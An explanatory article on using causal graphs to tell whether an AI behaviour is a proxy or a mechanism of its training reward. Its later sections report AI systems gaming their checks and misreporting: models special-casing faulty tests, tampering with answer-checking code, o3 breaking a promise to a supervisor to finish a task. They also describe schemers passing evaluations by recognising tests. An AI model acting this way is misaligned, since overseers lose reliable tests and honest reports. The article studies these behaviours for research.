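# Proxy or mechanism: using causal graphs to test how an AI system's behaviour relates to its training signal

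## Forks, mediators and colliders

Developers train AI systems with a signal, which for a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) is often a reward. A person or a second model scores each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose long answers score better than short ones. The grader may be rewarding length, or it may be rewarding thoroughness and be indifferent to length, since long answers tend to be the thorough ones. Both explanations fit the correlation, but they call for different fixes.

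Causal graphs are a way to write down such rival explanations and work out where they differ. The method grew out of the work of the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and much of its modern form comes from books by Judea Pearl and by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the wider field as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and stresses that it needs assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics. A graph is a compact way to state those extra assumptions.

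Throughout, R is the training signal, B is a behaviour (an observable property of the system's outputs or actions), and H is a hidden driver, an unmeasured factor that may influence both. In the running example, B=1 means that an answer is long, R=1 that it gets a high score, and H=1 that it is thorough. The example is imaginary, with probabilities chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

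A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes, since adding an intermediate step can make a direct cause indirect. The arrows may not form a loop, so the graph is usually called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards. Leaving out an arrow is also a causal claim. For example, a graph with no arrow from B to R implies that length has no direct effect on the score.

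Behind the graph stand structural equations, one per variable, which compute its value from its parents and some noise. In the formal definition of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, a structural causal model has four parts: background variables whose values come from outside, the variables inside the model, a function for each of the inside variables, and a probability distribution over the background ones. If thoroughness drives both length and score, the equations might be these:

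- H is 1 with probability 0.5.
- B copies H, except that noise flips it in one answer out of ten.
- R copies H, except that separate noise flips it in one answer out of five.

So 90% of thorough answers are long, compared with 10% of other answers, and 80% of thorough answers score high, compared with 20% of other answers. The graph contains less information than the equations because it shows that R depends on H but not how.

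An intervention, written do(B=1), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for B with B = 1, leaves the other equations unchanged, and removes the arrows into B from the graph. Flipping a coin to decide whether each answer must be long or short does the same thing in practice, which is why researchers run randomised trials.

Seeing a value and setting it can have very different consequences. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with an observer who learns only the sum and difference of two dice. If the observer sees that the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so the difference is zero. But if the observer misreports the sum as 2, the probability that the difference is zero remains one in six.

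### The fork and the chain

The equations above describe a fork, B ← H → R, also known as a common cause. Nine in ten long answers are thorough, so the share of long answers with a high score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For short answers, the share is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. In a typical batch of 100 answers, 37 are long with a high score, 13 are long with a low score, 13 are short with a high score and 37 are short with a low score, so length and score are clearly correlated.

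If the coin flip decides the length instead, it has no influence on thoroughness, so half of the long answers are thorough and half are not, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 of them score high. The figure for short answers is also 0.50, so setting B does not change R. Length here is a proxy for the score because it carries information about the score without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a similar fork, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman both eat bananas and suffer migraines. She has a migraine on about 65% of the days she eats a banana and 12% of other days, but if an intervention decides whether she eats one, the figure is 26% either way.

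Reversing the arrow between H and B turns the fork into a chain, B → H → R. Half of the answers are now long for reasons outside the graph, and length makes an answer more likely to be thorough: 90% of long answers are thorough, compared with 10% of short ones. The score depends on thoroughness as before. H is now a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. The probability that an answer is long, thorough and high-scoring is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36, the same as in the fork, and the other seven combinations of H, B and R also match. Because the joint distributions are identical, passively collected records cannot favour one graph over the other, however many there are and even if thoroughness is measured perfectly.

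Setting answer length by coin flip distinguishes the graphs. In the chain, forcing an answer to be long makes it thorough nine times in ten. As a result, 74% of the long answers score high, compared with 26% of the short ones, so setting B shifts R by 0.48.

That shift depends on H being free to change with length. If someone sets the length but holds thoroughness fixed, for example by padding finished answers with empty sentences, the score in the chain does not change. The claim "length raises the score" therefore holds for asking for longer answers but not for padding them, so an experimenter has to say which was done.

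### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the first precise account of when a third factor explains a correlation, in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared posthumously in 1956. By his common cause principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) presents it, if two events occur together more often than chance would have it, then one causes the other or both have an earlier common cause. In the second case the common cause has to meet four conditions. For B, R and H they are:

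- P(B and R | H) = P(B | H) × P(R | H)
- P(B and R | not H) = P(B | not H) × P(R | not H)
- P(B | H) > P(B | not H)
- P(R | H) > P(R | not H)

The first two conditions mean that H screens off B from R. If we know whether an answer is thorough, knowing that it is long doesn't help us predict its score. In the fork, 72% of thorough answers are both long and high-scoring (0.9 × 0.8), as are 2% of the others (0.1 × 0.2). Together the four conditions entail the original correlation. Here, 37% of all answers are both long and high-scoring, whereas independence would give 25%. Reichenbach's idea fits the standard barometer example, in which a falling barometer and a storm go together because a drop in air pressure causes both. If the pressure drops while the barometer is broken, the storm is just as likely.

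A variable that screens off a correlation need not be a common cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns. In the chain B → H → R, thoroughness meets all four conditions but is an effect of length. A common cause also need not screen off the whole correlation. If thoroughness and the ease of the question both affect length and score, conditioning on thoroughness alone leaves some correlation between length and score. The principle doesn't settle individual cases either. In the fork, 36 of the 37 long, high-scoring answers are thorough, and the other is long and high-scoring by chance.

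Mathematicians have proved that any classical probability model can be enlarged so that every correlation in it has a common cause satisfying Reichenbach's conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this makes Reichenbach's common cause principle, on its own, unfalsifiable. Someone can therefore always suggest that an unnamed hidden driver H explains both B and R, so the suggestion is weak evidence for anything. It becomes a testable rival explanation when someone says what H is, or what should happen to R when B changes and H does not.

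Modern causal modelling replaces Reichenbach's principle with two broader assumptions, either of which can fail. Under the causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can carry further information about it. Under the faithfulness condition, the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. This rules out, for example, a cause that acts along two paths whose effects cancel exactly. The Markov condition lets us derive independences from a graph, and faithfulness lets us infer graphs from independences.

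Even where these assumptions hold, the observed independences usually identify only a Markov equivalence class, which is the set of all graphs that imply the same independences. The fork B ← H → R is in the same class as the chains B → H → R and B ← H ← R. If the variables take a few discrete values and nothing is assumed about the form of the equations, observational data can't distinguish between graphs in the same class. With continuous variables, the observed distribution can sometimes determine the whole graph, as it does when the equations are linear, the noise terms are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed.

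Knowing the order of events also helps, as long as no common cause is missing from the graph. If thoroughness is determined before length, we can rule out the chain from B to H. The order is hard to establish for a written answer because thoroughness and length both develop during writing.

In another possible chain, H → B → R, thoroughness makes answers long and the grader actually rewards length, so B is the mediator. This graph lies outside the fork's equivalence class, because B screens off H from R. If the share of high scores is still 74% for long answers and 26% for short ones, the two graphs make different predictions about the long answers. Under H → B → R, thorough and superficial long answers score high equally often, 74% of the time. Under the fork, the thorough ones do so 80% of the time and the superficial ones 20%. A few hundred answers with reliable labels for thoroughness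 would be enough to tell the two graphs apart without an experiment.

The advantage disappears without the labels. If only B and R are recorded, all three graphs yield the same batch of 37, 13, 13 and 37.

| Graph | High scores among long / short answers, as observed | High scores after setting length to long / short | If H is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ← H → R | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.50 / 0.50 | H screens off B from R |
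| B → H → R | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.26 | H screens off B from R |
| H → B → R | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.26 | B screens off H from R |

### Colliders

A collider is a variable with two causes, such as C in A → C ← B. If the causes are independent, they become correlated when someone holds the collider fixed or selects cases by its value. Doing the same with the middle variable of a fork or chain removes the correlation that passes through it.

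Suppose that length and score are independent, that half of all answers are long and half have high scores, and that a reviewer reads only answers that are long or high-scoring. Half of the long answers the reviewer reads have high scores, but all of the short ones do, because the filter removes short answers with low scores. This selection alone produces a strong negative correlation between length and score. In the running example, the same filter turns a positive correlation negative without any change to the grader. It removes the 37 short, low-scoring answers from the batch of 100, and among those left, 74% of the long answers and 100% of the short ones have high scores.

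A study conditions on a collider whenever both the supposed cause and the supposed effect influence which cases get into the sample. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* cites Berkson's bias, an example from epidemiology in which two risk factors that are unrelated in the general population show a spurious negative association among hospital patients. Controlling for a common cause removes a misleading correlation, but "control for everything available" is poor advice because controlling for a collider can create one.

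Colliders are useful for inferring graphs from data. Among graphs without hidden common causes, X → Y ← Z is the only one in which X and Z are independent at first and dependent once Y is known, so algorithms that do this search for that pattern. The pattern is less decisive if hidden common causes are possible, because it also appears when X and Y share one unrecorded cause and Y and Z share another.

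### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Pearl calls the ladder of causation.

The lowest of the three levels is association, P(R | B), which is how often long answers score high. Records are enough to answer this. The next level is intervention, P(R | do(B)), which is how often answers would score high if someone made them long. The top level is the counterfactual, which concerns a case that has already happened, such as whether a long answer that scored high would also have scored high had it been short. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels the corresponding activities seeing, doing and imagining.

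Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. For example, the answers for the fork and the chain are the same at the first level but differ at the second.

The third level is also distinct from the second, though people overlook this more often. In the fork, length does not enter the equation for R, so a long, high-scoring answer would have kept its score if it had been short. In either chain, 74% of long answers and 26% of short ones score high in a perfect randomised experiment, but these figures do not determine what would have happened to a particular answer. At one extreme, every answer that would score high when short would also score high when long. Then 26 out of every 74 long, high-scoring answers would have kept their score if short, and the other 48 (65%) owe it to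 their length. At the other extreme, none would have kept it, so all of them owe it to their length. Different structural equations produce each extreme, but both give the same experimental results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models applies the same exercise to a worker who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. If exposure raises the risk of lung cancer from 6% to 11%, the probability that the worker would have stayed healthy without it could be anywhere from about 45% to 100%. An American civil court asks whether that probability exceeds one half, which can't be determined from these data.

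"Proxy" and "mechanism" are both claims at the second level. Length is a proxy for the score if the two correlate but changing length alone would not change the score, and it is a mechanism of the signal if changing it alone would. A correlation supports only what the two claims have in common. "This answer got its high score because it was long" is a claim at the third level, and supporting it requires a model of how the grader works as well as an experiment.

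*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to research on the inner workings of language models. It finds that researchers often describe evidence from one level in the language of a higher one. If a model's internal activity predicts that the model will refuse a request, the paper accepts the conclusion that refusal can be decoded from that activity, but not that the activity produces the refusal, because something earlier in the network might drive both.

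### Part proxy, part mechanism

A behaviour can be both a proxy and a mechanism. For example, thoroughness (H) may raise the score (R) directly and also make answers longer (B), while the grader gives some credit for length itself. The graph is then H → B → R with an extra arrow from H to R, and H is a confounder, a common cause of B and R that distorts the estimate of B's effect on R.

Leave the link from thoroughness to length as it was, and let the grader give high scores at these rates:

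| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Not thorough | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Long answers still score high 74% of the time overall, and short ones 26%. But setting the length to long instead of short now raises the rate of high scores from 38% to 62%. Length therefore causes 24 points of the observed 48-point gap, and the other 24 come from thoroughness.

Many splits other than an even one would also fit. Changing the four rates can make the effect of length larger, smaller or even negative without changing the observed 74% and 26%. If thorough answers score high at a rate of 0.81 when long and 0.89 when short, and other answers at 0.11 and 0.19, making an answer long lowers its chance of a high score by 0.08. Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical case with a starker reversal. Doctors give a drug mostly to patients with a symptom that happens to indicate natural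 resistance to the disease. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. The effect of B is therefore not identifiable from B and R alone, meaning that the data and assumptions do not determine it uniquely, or even determine its sign without further assumptions.

If someone has measured H well, they can recover the effect of B on R in this graph. They take the rate of high scores for long answers separately among thorough and superficial answers, then average the two rates, weighting each by that kind's share of all answers. Here each share is a half, so the result is (0.77 + 0.47) / 2 = 0.62. In symbols, P(R | do(B)) is the sum over h of P(R | B, H=h) × P(H=h). This works when the variables adjusted for meet Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that they block every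 path between B and R that starts with an arrow into B, and that none of them is a descendant of B.

The second half of that condition is easy to forget. The formula gives an effect of zero for the fork, which is correct. It also gives zero for the chain B → H → R, which has identical data, but there the true effect of setting length is 0.48, because the adjustment removes the path through which length has its effect. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) states that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds. Anyone who reports that an effect "disappears after controlling for" a third factor has therefore already assumed which way the arrow between that factor and the behaviour points.

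## Drawing the rival graphs before testing

Suppose a coding model receives a problem with one faulty test and writes a program that returns the wrong answer for that test's input so that the test passes. The claim that "training made it do that" can mean three different things, each with its own graph.

It may be about scoring (what earned reward within an episode), learning (what that reward then trained into the weights), or running (what produces the behaviour when the finished model is given a new prompt). An episode is one attempt at a task, made up of the actions that share a reward, and the weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its output. In scoring, the grader may reward the behaviour itself or something that comes with it.

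Accurate labels do not guarantee that a model learns the intended behaviour. In the main experiment of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each included an incorrect test. They also told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, which it did 28% of the time. They then trained the model only on honest solutions, 146 in all, with the instruction removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased more often than before. When they kept the instruction during training, the rate fell.

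The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. In half of the reasoning texts in the training set, the model mentioned the tests, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, so training strengthened that way of thinking along with the honest answers. GPT-4.1, which special-cased often before training, did so less after training on the same data, though still more than when the instruction stayed in. The researchers doubt that this effect explains why leading models cheat today, but it means we cannot infer that training rewarded a behaviour just because the model shows it.

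A behaviour learned in training can also depend on a cue in the prompt at run time. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small open models had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the code that checked the answers. During training, each prompt ended with an extra sentence saying that the test would pass perfectly if the model made no errors. Both models learned to cheat almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the cheating almost stopped. An account of the models' behaviour at run time therefore has to include the prompt as well as the training.

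### Unrolling the training loop

Weights produce behaviour, behaviour earns reward, and reward changes the weights. With one node for each, the arrows form a loop, which a causal graph may not contain. Giving every variable a time index removes it:

W₀ → B₀ → R₀ → W₁ → B₁ → R₁ → W₂ → …

This chain still lacks some arrows. The prompt X affects the behaviour and usually the reward. The old weights affect the new ones directly, because training adjusts them and doesn't start afresh. The behaviour also has its own arrow into the new weights, as the simplest rule for reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes plain:

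W₁ = W₀ + α × R₀ × ∇ log P(B₀ | X₀, W₀)

The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that most increases the probability of the behaviour the model has just produced, given the prompt. The constant α sets the general step size. Reward affects only how far the weights move, while the behaviour and the prompt determine the direction, so two training runs with identical rewards can change the model in different ways.

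In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, B₀ included both the reasoning and the answer, and the update used a different prompt from the one that had produced them. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* also changes the prompt between generation and training, in this case to reduce misbehaviour. The method generates answers from prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers paired with prompts that permit it. Models trained this way did not learn to flatter users or to special-case incorrect tests, even though the flawed reward stayed the same.

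A commenter on the GPT-4o-mini experiment pointed out a further subtlety in the rule. The update makes the model's text more likely through whatever change to the weights does so most easily, and that change doesn't necessarily strengthen the computation that first produced the text.

Time indices also show the direction of influence between reward and behaviour. R₀ can affect B₁ but not B₀, because B₀ came first. A belief about the reward can affect B₀, where "belief" means information in the weights or the prompt about what the grader will reward. The belief needs its own node because it can be false and because someone can change it without changing the reward.

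Everitt, Fox and colleagues write in a series on causal models of AI agents that an arrow can carry information in both directions but influence only forwards. A trained model's behaviour is therefore evidence about the rewards it was trained on, but changing that behaviour now does not change those rewards.

An experimenter who intervenes on the grading has to specify whether the change comes before or after training. *Discovering Agents* (2022) distinguishes object-level variables, such as a single action, from mechanism variables, which set how the object-level variables respond to their causes. A model's weights are mechanism variables for its behaviour. If developers change the grading rule before training, as in retraining experiments, the weights can adapt to it, so comparing the resulting models shows what the reward produces. If they change it once the weights are fixed, as in most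 tests of finished models, the model can respond only to what it sees or already believes. Everitt and colleagues call this later change a "post-policy" intervention, where the policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions.

### The behavioral selection model

A real training run has thousands of steps, too many to draw. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a compressed graph in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). It represents the system as a set of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is roughly how much the actions would change without it. The central claim is that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern being selected.

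Some patterns make the system more likely to take whichever actions they predict will lead to an outcome X. Mallen calls such a pattern a motivation, or an X-seeker. The label describes how the system's actions depend on its inputs, and doesn't imply that the network contains anything resembling a motive.

Mallen's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second model that grades answers. The graph runs from the pattern to its actions, the tests and the score, reward, influence in deployment (when the system does real work), and then the deployed system's effects. An analyst predicts how a pattern will fare by working out which actions it would cause and tracing how much they raise its influence.

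Now suppose the software also writes each reward to a log file that training never reads. Passing tests is then a common cause of two numbers:

logged reward ← tests passed → reward used in training

Suppose a system seeks a high number in the log. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, doing so also raises the reward used in training, and training strengthens the motivation. If it can edit the log file, the edit intervenes only on the logged number, so the reward used in training doesn't change and training doesn't strengthen the motivation. Whether training selects this motivation therefore depends on what the system can do, including which files it can write to.

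A system that seeks the reward used in training would do the opposite. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), if a bug let it overwrite that reward, it would do so even with failing tests and a low score in the log. We can't tell the two systems apart using training records from a period when neither the reward nor the logged score was editable, but we could in a sandbox where both are.

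The same problem arises on a larger scale with three families of motivation that could all earn the maximum reward:

| | What it pursues | Why it earns reward in training | What to expect in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward itself | Reward is the goal | Probably acts as though a grader were still scoring it |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that needs influence in deployment | Reward is a means of keeping that influence | Tries to gain lasting power |
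| Bundle of narrower motives (a "kludge") | Things that went with reward in training, such as passing tests or pleasing users | Together they cover the training tasks | Depends on the bundle, and may closely resemble training |

In the simplified graph, a pattern's actions affect its later influence only through reward, so training can't favour one of two motivations that earn the same reward, however much they would differ elsewhere. In a 2026 clarification, Mallen applied this to reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading). People often observe the hacking without asking which motivation produced it. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, whereas a bundle of habits tuned to the training tasks probably wouldn't produce a strategy unlike anything in those tasks.

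One proposed way to tell the families apart is an "honest test". Developers truthfully offer the system full control of its own training in an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should take the offer, even if it expects to be withdrawn afterwards. A schemer should decline, because being withdrawn would defeat its purpose, and so should an influence-seeker, which values influence in deployment for its own sake. The test fails if the system has learned to distrust such offers, because it will then decline whatever its motivation. Training against the test may teach it that distrust.

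Developers also change the graph when they test models. If they discard models that look bad, they add a second route to selection that bypasses reward, so reward no longer screens off everything else. This selects against reward-seekers that reveal themselves, but it can favour schemers good enough to pass the tests.

### Changing the belief about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They intervened on the belief node by training models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that treat a claim as fact.

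Changing one belief at a time was not enough, because a model can infer other beliefs from it. In a preliminary trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. A model that learns what the grader likes might similarly infer that users like it too, and comply for their sake. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. One copy believes that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other believes that these preferences are swapped.

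They tried this on saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The results were:

| | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
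|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the late model's behaviour came only from habits that don't depend on the grader, the two copies should have behaved alike. The 78-point gap is strong evidence against that graph, at least for this kind of task. Because the swap also reverses what the leadership wants, the gap measures how far the grader outweighs the leadership, not the grader's influence alone. Separate tests on neutral matters of coding style help distinguish the two influences. In those tests, sensitivity to the grader rose on average over the training run, while behaviour in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

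The researchers also tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, though, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking are separate properties. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model may skip difficult tests out of narrow habit without representing reward at all, and that a reward-seeker may behave well under a good grader. In practice, the two can occur together. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, the researchers measured an average shift of 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the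 original.

The experiment can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, since both act on what they believe the grader rewards. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning at the end of the capabilities run described a common reaction, that the model was "just" seeking reward on the current episode, but the researcher's own reading was "we can't tell what it is".

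### Objections to the model

In 2022, Alex Turner made the best-known argument against expecting training to produce reward-seekers, that "reward is not the optimization target". Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a developer rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the computations for recognising and grabbing trash. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already helping to produce the behaviour. Selection for reward also doesn't prove that the resulting system pursues reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but the animals it produced mostly pursue other things.

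*When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target* cites a reply by the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner still rejects the idea that reward is the target by definition, but has given up the supporting argument that a system would form its main habits before it knew what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

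The o3 results count against Turner's view but don't refute it. Turner's test for a reward optimiser is whether it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In the promise experiment, the late copy that believed the grader rewards honesty usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, which resembles choosing reward without the task. But Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more salient in general, which could explain some of the promise-keeping. They also show a late version of o3 that was asked for an odd number, noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones, and answered 4. This is a choice of reward over the task, but a single hand-picked transcript can't show that the preference is reliable.

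Another objection is that the outcome of training also depends on priors, the tendencies a system has before selection acts on them. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of one pattern against its rival by 1.1. A pattern that starts with 1% of the influence matches its rival after about 48 rounds, and one that starts with 0.01% needs about 97. If training stops at round 60, the starting point determines whether the pattern overtakes its rival. A pattern that never appears in any attempt can't gain influence at all, which may be why many models finish training without hacks that would have earned more reward.

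Mallen accepts this and compares selection to evidence that updates a prior. But arguments about the prior conflict. A single general goal may be simpler to encode than many narrow ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Schemers could have any of countless long-term goals, so there are more possible schemers, but critics reply that this count means little without knowing which possibilities neural networks tend to learn. Narrow habits need less reasoning at run time, which favours bundles. No one has measured these effects well enough to add them up.

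The model's most serious omission is reflection. A system that reasons about its own goals may change them in ways that reward did not select for, and systems that share memories may pass goals to one another. In the graph, both would be arrows into later behaviour that bypass reward. In the 2026 clarification, Mallen conceded that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. The model is therefore most reliable for systems whose behaviour still comes mostly from training, and less reliable for systems that keep learning after release.

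### Selection creates correlations

Reward is often a collider, because several traits can earn it. Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems and, independently, special-cases the tests in 20% of its attempts, and that either is enough for reward. Out of 100 attempts:

| | Special-cased | Not special-cased |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 12, rewarded | 48, rewarded |
| Not solved | 8, rewarded | 32, not rewarded |

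Across all attempts, special-casing is equally common whether or not the model solved the problem. Among the 68 rewarded attempts, it occurs in 20% of the solved ones and in every unsolved one. This difference comes entirely from selecting rewarded attempts, so anyone who reads only those will wrongly conclude that the model cheats when it is stuck.

Training that keeps only rewarded attempts conditions exactly on the collider. The simple update rule above does the same if rewards are 1 or 0, because a reward of 0 cancels the update. Many practical methods also push the model away from below-average attempts, so their selection is a matter of degree.

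The correlation depends on how the traits combine to affect the chance of reward. If that chance is 80% with both traits, 40% with only one and 20% with neither, each trait doubles it whether or not the other is present. Special-casing then occurs in a third of the rewarded attempts whether or not the model solved the problem, so there is no correlation. In general, two independent traits stay independent among rewarded cases only if the probability of reward is a product of one factor for each trait.

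Filtering out the cheating attempts may also have contributed to the GPT-4o-mini result. One commenter suggested that some problems are hard to special-case, so the closest a model can get to cheating on them is to talk about the tests. The filter would then mostly remove attempts at the other problems, leaving a training set with a larger share of talk about cheating. The researchers replied that they had sampled ten attempts per problem, so an honest one often survived even where cheating was common. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

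Choosing which models to release is selection too. Suppose a model can pass an honesty evaluation by being honest or by recognising that it is being tested. If we learn that a model that passed is dishonest elsewhere, we can infer that it recognises tests. But impairing that ability would not make it honest, because the two traits are linked by the selection and not by an arrow in the graph.

### A template

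Before running a test, an investigator can write down four things. For the model that special-cased a faulty test, they might be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Variables | The faulty test, the belief about what the grader rewards, the belief about what users want, and special-casing |
| Stage | Running: the weights are fixed apart from the change in beliefs |
| Rival graphs | Faulty test → special-casing (habit); belief about the grader → special-casing; belief about users → special-casing |
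| Prediction on which they differ | Give two copies the same faulty test. One believes that the grader rewards passing and users want correct code, and the other believes the reverse. Habit predicts equal rates, the grader graph a higher rate in the first copy, and the user graph a higher rate in the second. |

The list should also record which attempts or models someone filtered out before the investigator saw the data. If two rival graphs give the same predictions in every row, the experiment can't distinguish them, and the investigator needs a different intervention before collecting more data.

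## Does the reward pay for the behaviour or for something that comes with it?

At the scoring stage, a behaviour is a mechanism of the signal if the causal graph has an arrow from the behaviour to the reward, and only a proxy if it doesn't. Mistaking a proxy for a mechanism leads to one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted Goodhart failures into four types. This one is the causal type, in which the measure correlates with the goal without causing it, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal.

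*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies this question to answer length. Suppose informativeness makes answers both longer and better. A reward model may then use length as a sign of quality, and a language model trained on its scores will write longer answers that are no better.

Whether rewarding length fails depends on how the answers get longer. If a developer just picked the longest of several finished answers, the choice would still favour informative ones, because informativeness made them long. Length fails as a target when something makes answers longer without making them more informative. Training can easily do that, since padding an answer is easier than adding information.

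Causal Goodhart also has limits as an explanation. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised answers against a small model, the large model's score rose at first and later fell. They expected causal Goodhart to behave like the regressional type, in which the measure contains noise. Under simple assumptions about the noise, the true score then keeps rising, only more slowly than the measure. They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal type, in which a relationship found in the training data no longer holds outside the range of that data. So if answers get worse as they get longer, a fork alone doesn't explain it.

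### Human approval and the learned score

"Length raises the reward" can refer to two quantities. One is human approval, Y, which is how much people like an answer. The other is the training signal, R, which here is a reward model's score. The reward model learns from pairs of answers and a record of which one people chose. In the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer 1 depends on the difference in scores:

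P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Length can be a mere proxy for approval and still be a real cause of the score. A linear example with a hidden driver H, informativeness, shows how. Let all quantities be deviations from their averages, and let H and the noise terms e₁, e₂ and e₃ be independent with variance 1:

- Content: C = H + e₁
- Length: B = H + e₂
- Approval: Y = 2C
- The reward model's reading of content: M = C + e₃

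Length doesn't appear in the equation for approval, so its true effect on approval is zero. The reward model has access to length and to the noisy reading M, but not to C itself. Suppose it learns the weights in R = aM + bB that best predict approval. M has variance 3, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The covariance of approval with M is 4, and with B it is 2. Least squares then requires:

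3a + b = 4
a + 2b = 2

The solution is a = 1.2 and b = 0.4. Since a computer calculates R from M and B, the weight of 0.4 is a causal effect on the score. Adding five units of padding without changing the content raises the score by 2 but does not affect approval.

Length gets weight because M is a noisy reading of content. Length carries information about the part of the content that M misses, since content and length both depend on H. If the reward model had an exact reading of content, the first equation would be 2a + b = 4, giving a = 2 and b = 0. In general, if the noise in M has variance s, length gets a weight of 2s / (3 + 2s), which approaches 1 as s grows. More training data doesn't remove this weight, because the estimate converges to 0.4.

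Fokoué (2026) simulated the same structure in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, with "user engagement" as the hidden driver, and obtained a length weight of about 0.53. The paper doesn't state the variances behind that figure, but noise of variance 1.7 in the content reading would produce it if the other variances stayed at 1.

The learned score is valid as a prediction, because among answers that people and models write naturally, a longer answer is better on average than a shorter one with the same M. Problems arise when a language model trains on the score and changes length in ways that the data never contained. Ordinary accuracy tests can't detect this, and they even favour the biased score, which explains 70% of the variance in approval, compared with 67% for the best score that leaves out length.

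### Editing one feature

An experimenter can test whether length affects the score by changing the length of an answer, holding the rest fixed and scoring it again. Reward models suit this test well because they can score both versions of the same answer, whereas a patient in a clinical trial either takes a drug or doesn't. The experimenter can even answer the counterfactual question of whether a particular long answer would have scored as well if it were short by running the model twice.

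It is difficult to edit one feature of a text without changing others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how far reward models respond to features such as sentiment or helpfulness. If the negative texts in a dataset also have more typos, comparing them with the positive texts measures the effect of both sentiment and typos. So they had GPT-4o rewrite each text to flip only the feature being studied, but it nearly always corrected typos too, whichever way it was changing the sentiment.

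Their solution was to rewrite twice and compare the two rewrites with each other. Take a negative film review with typos and these invented scores:

| Version | Sentiment | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 4 |
| First rewrite | Positive | No | 7 |
| Second rewrite | Negative | No | 6 |

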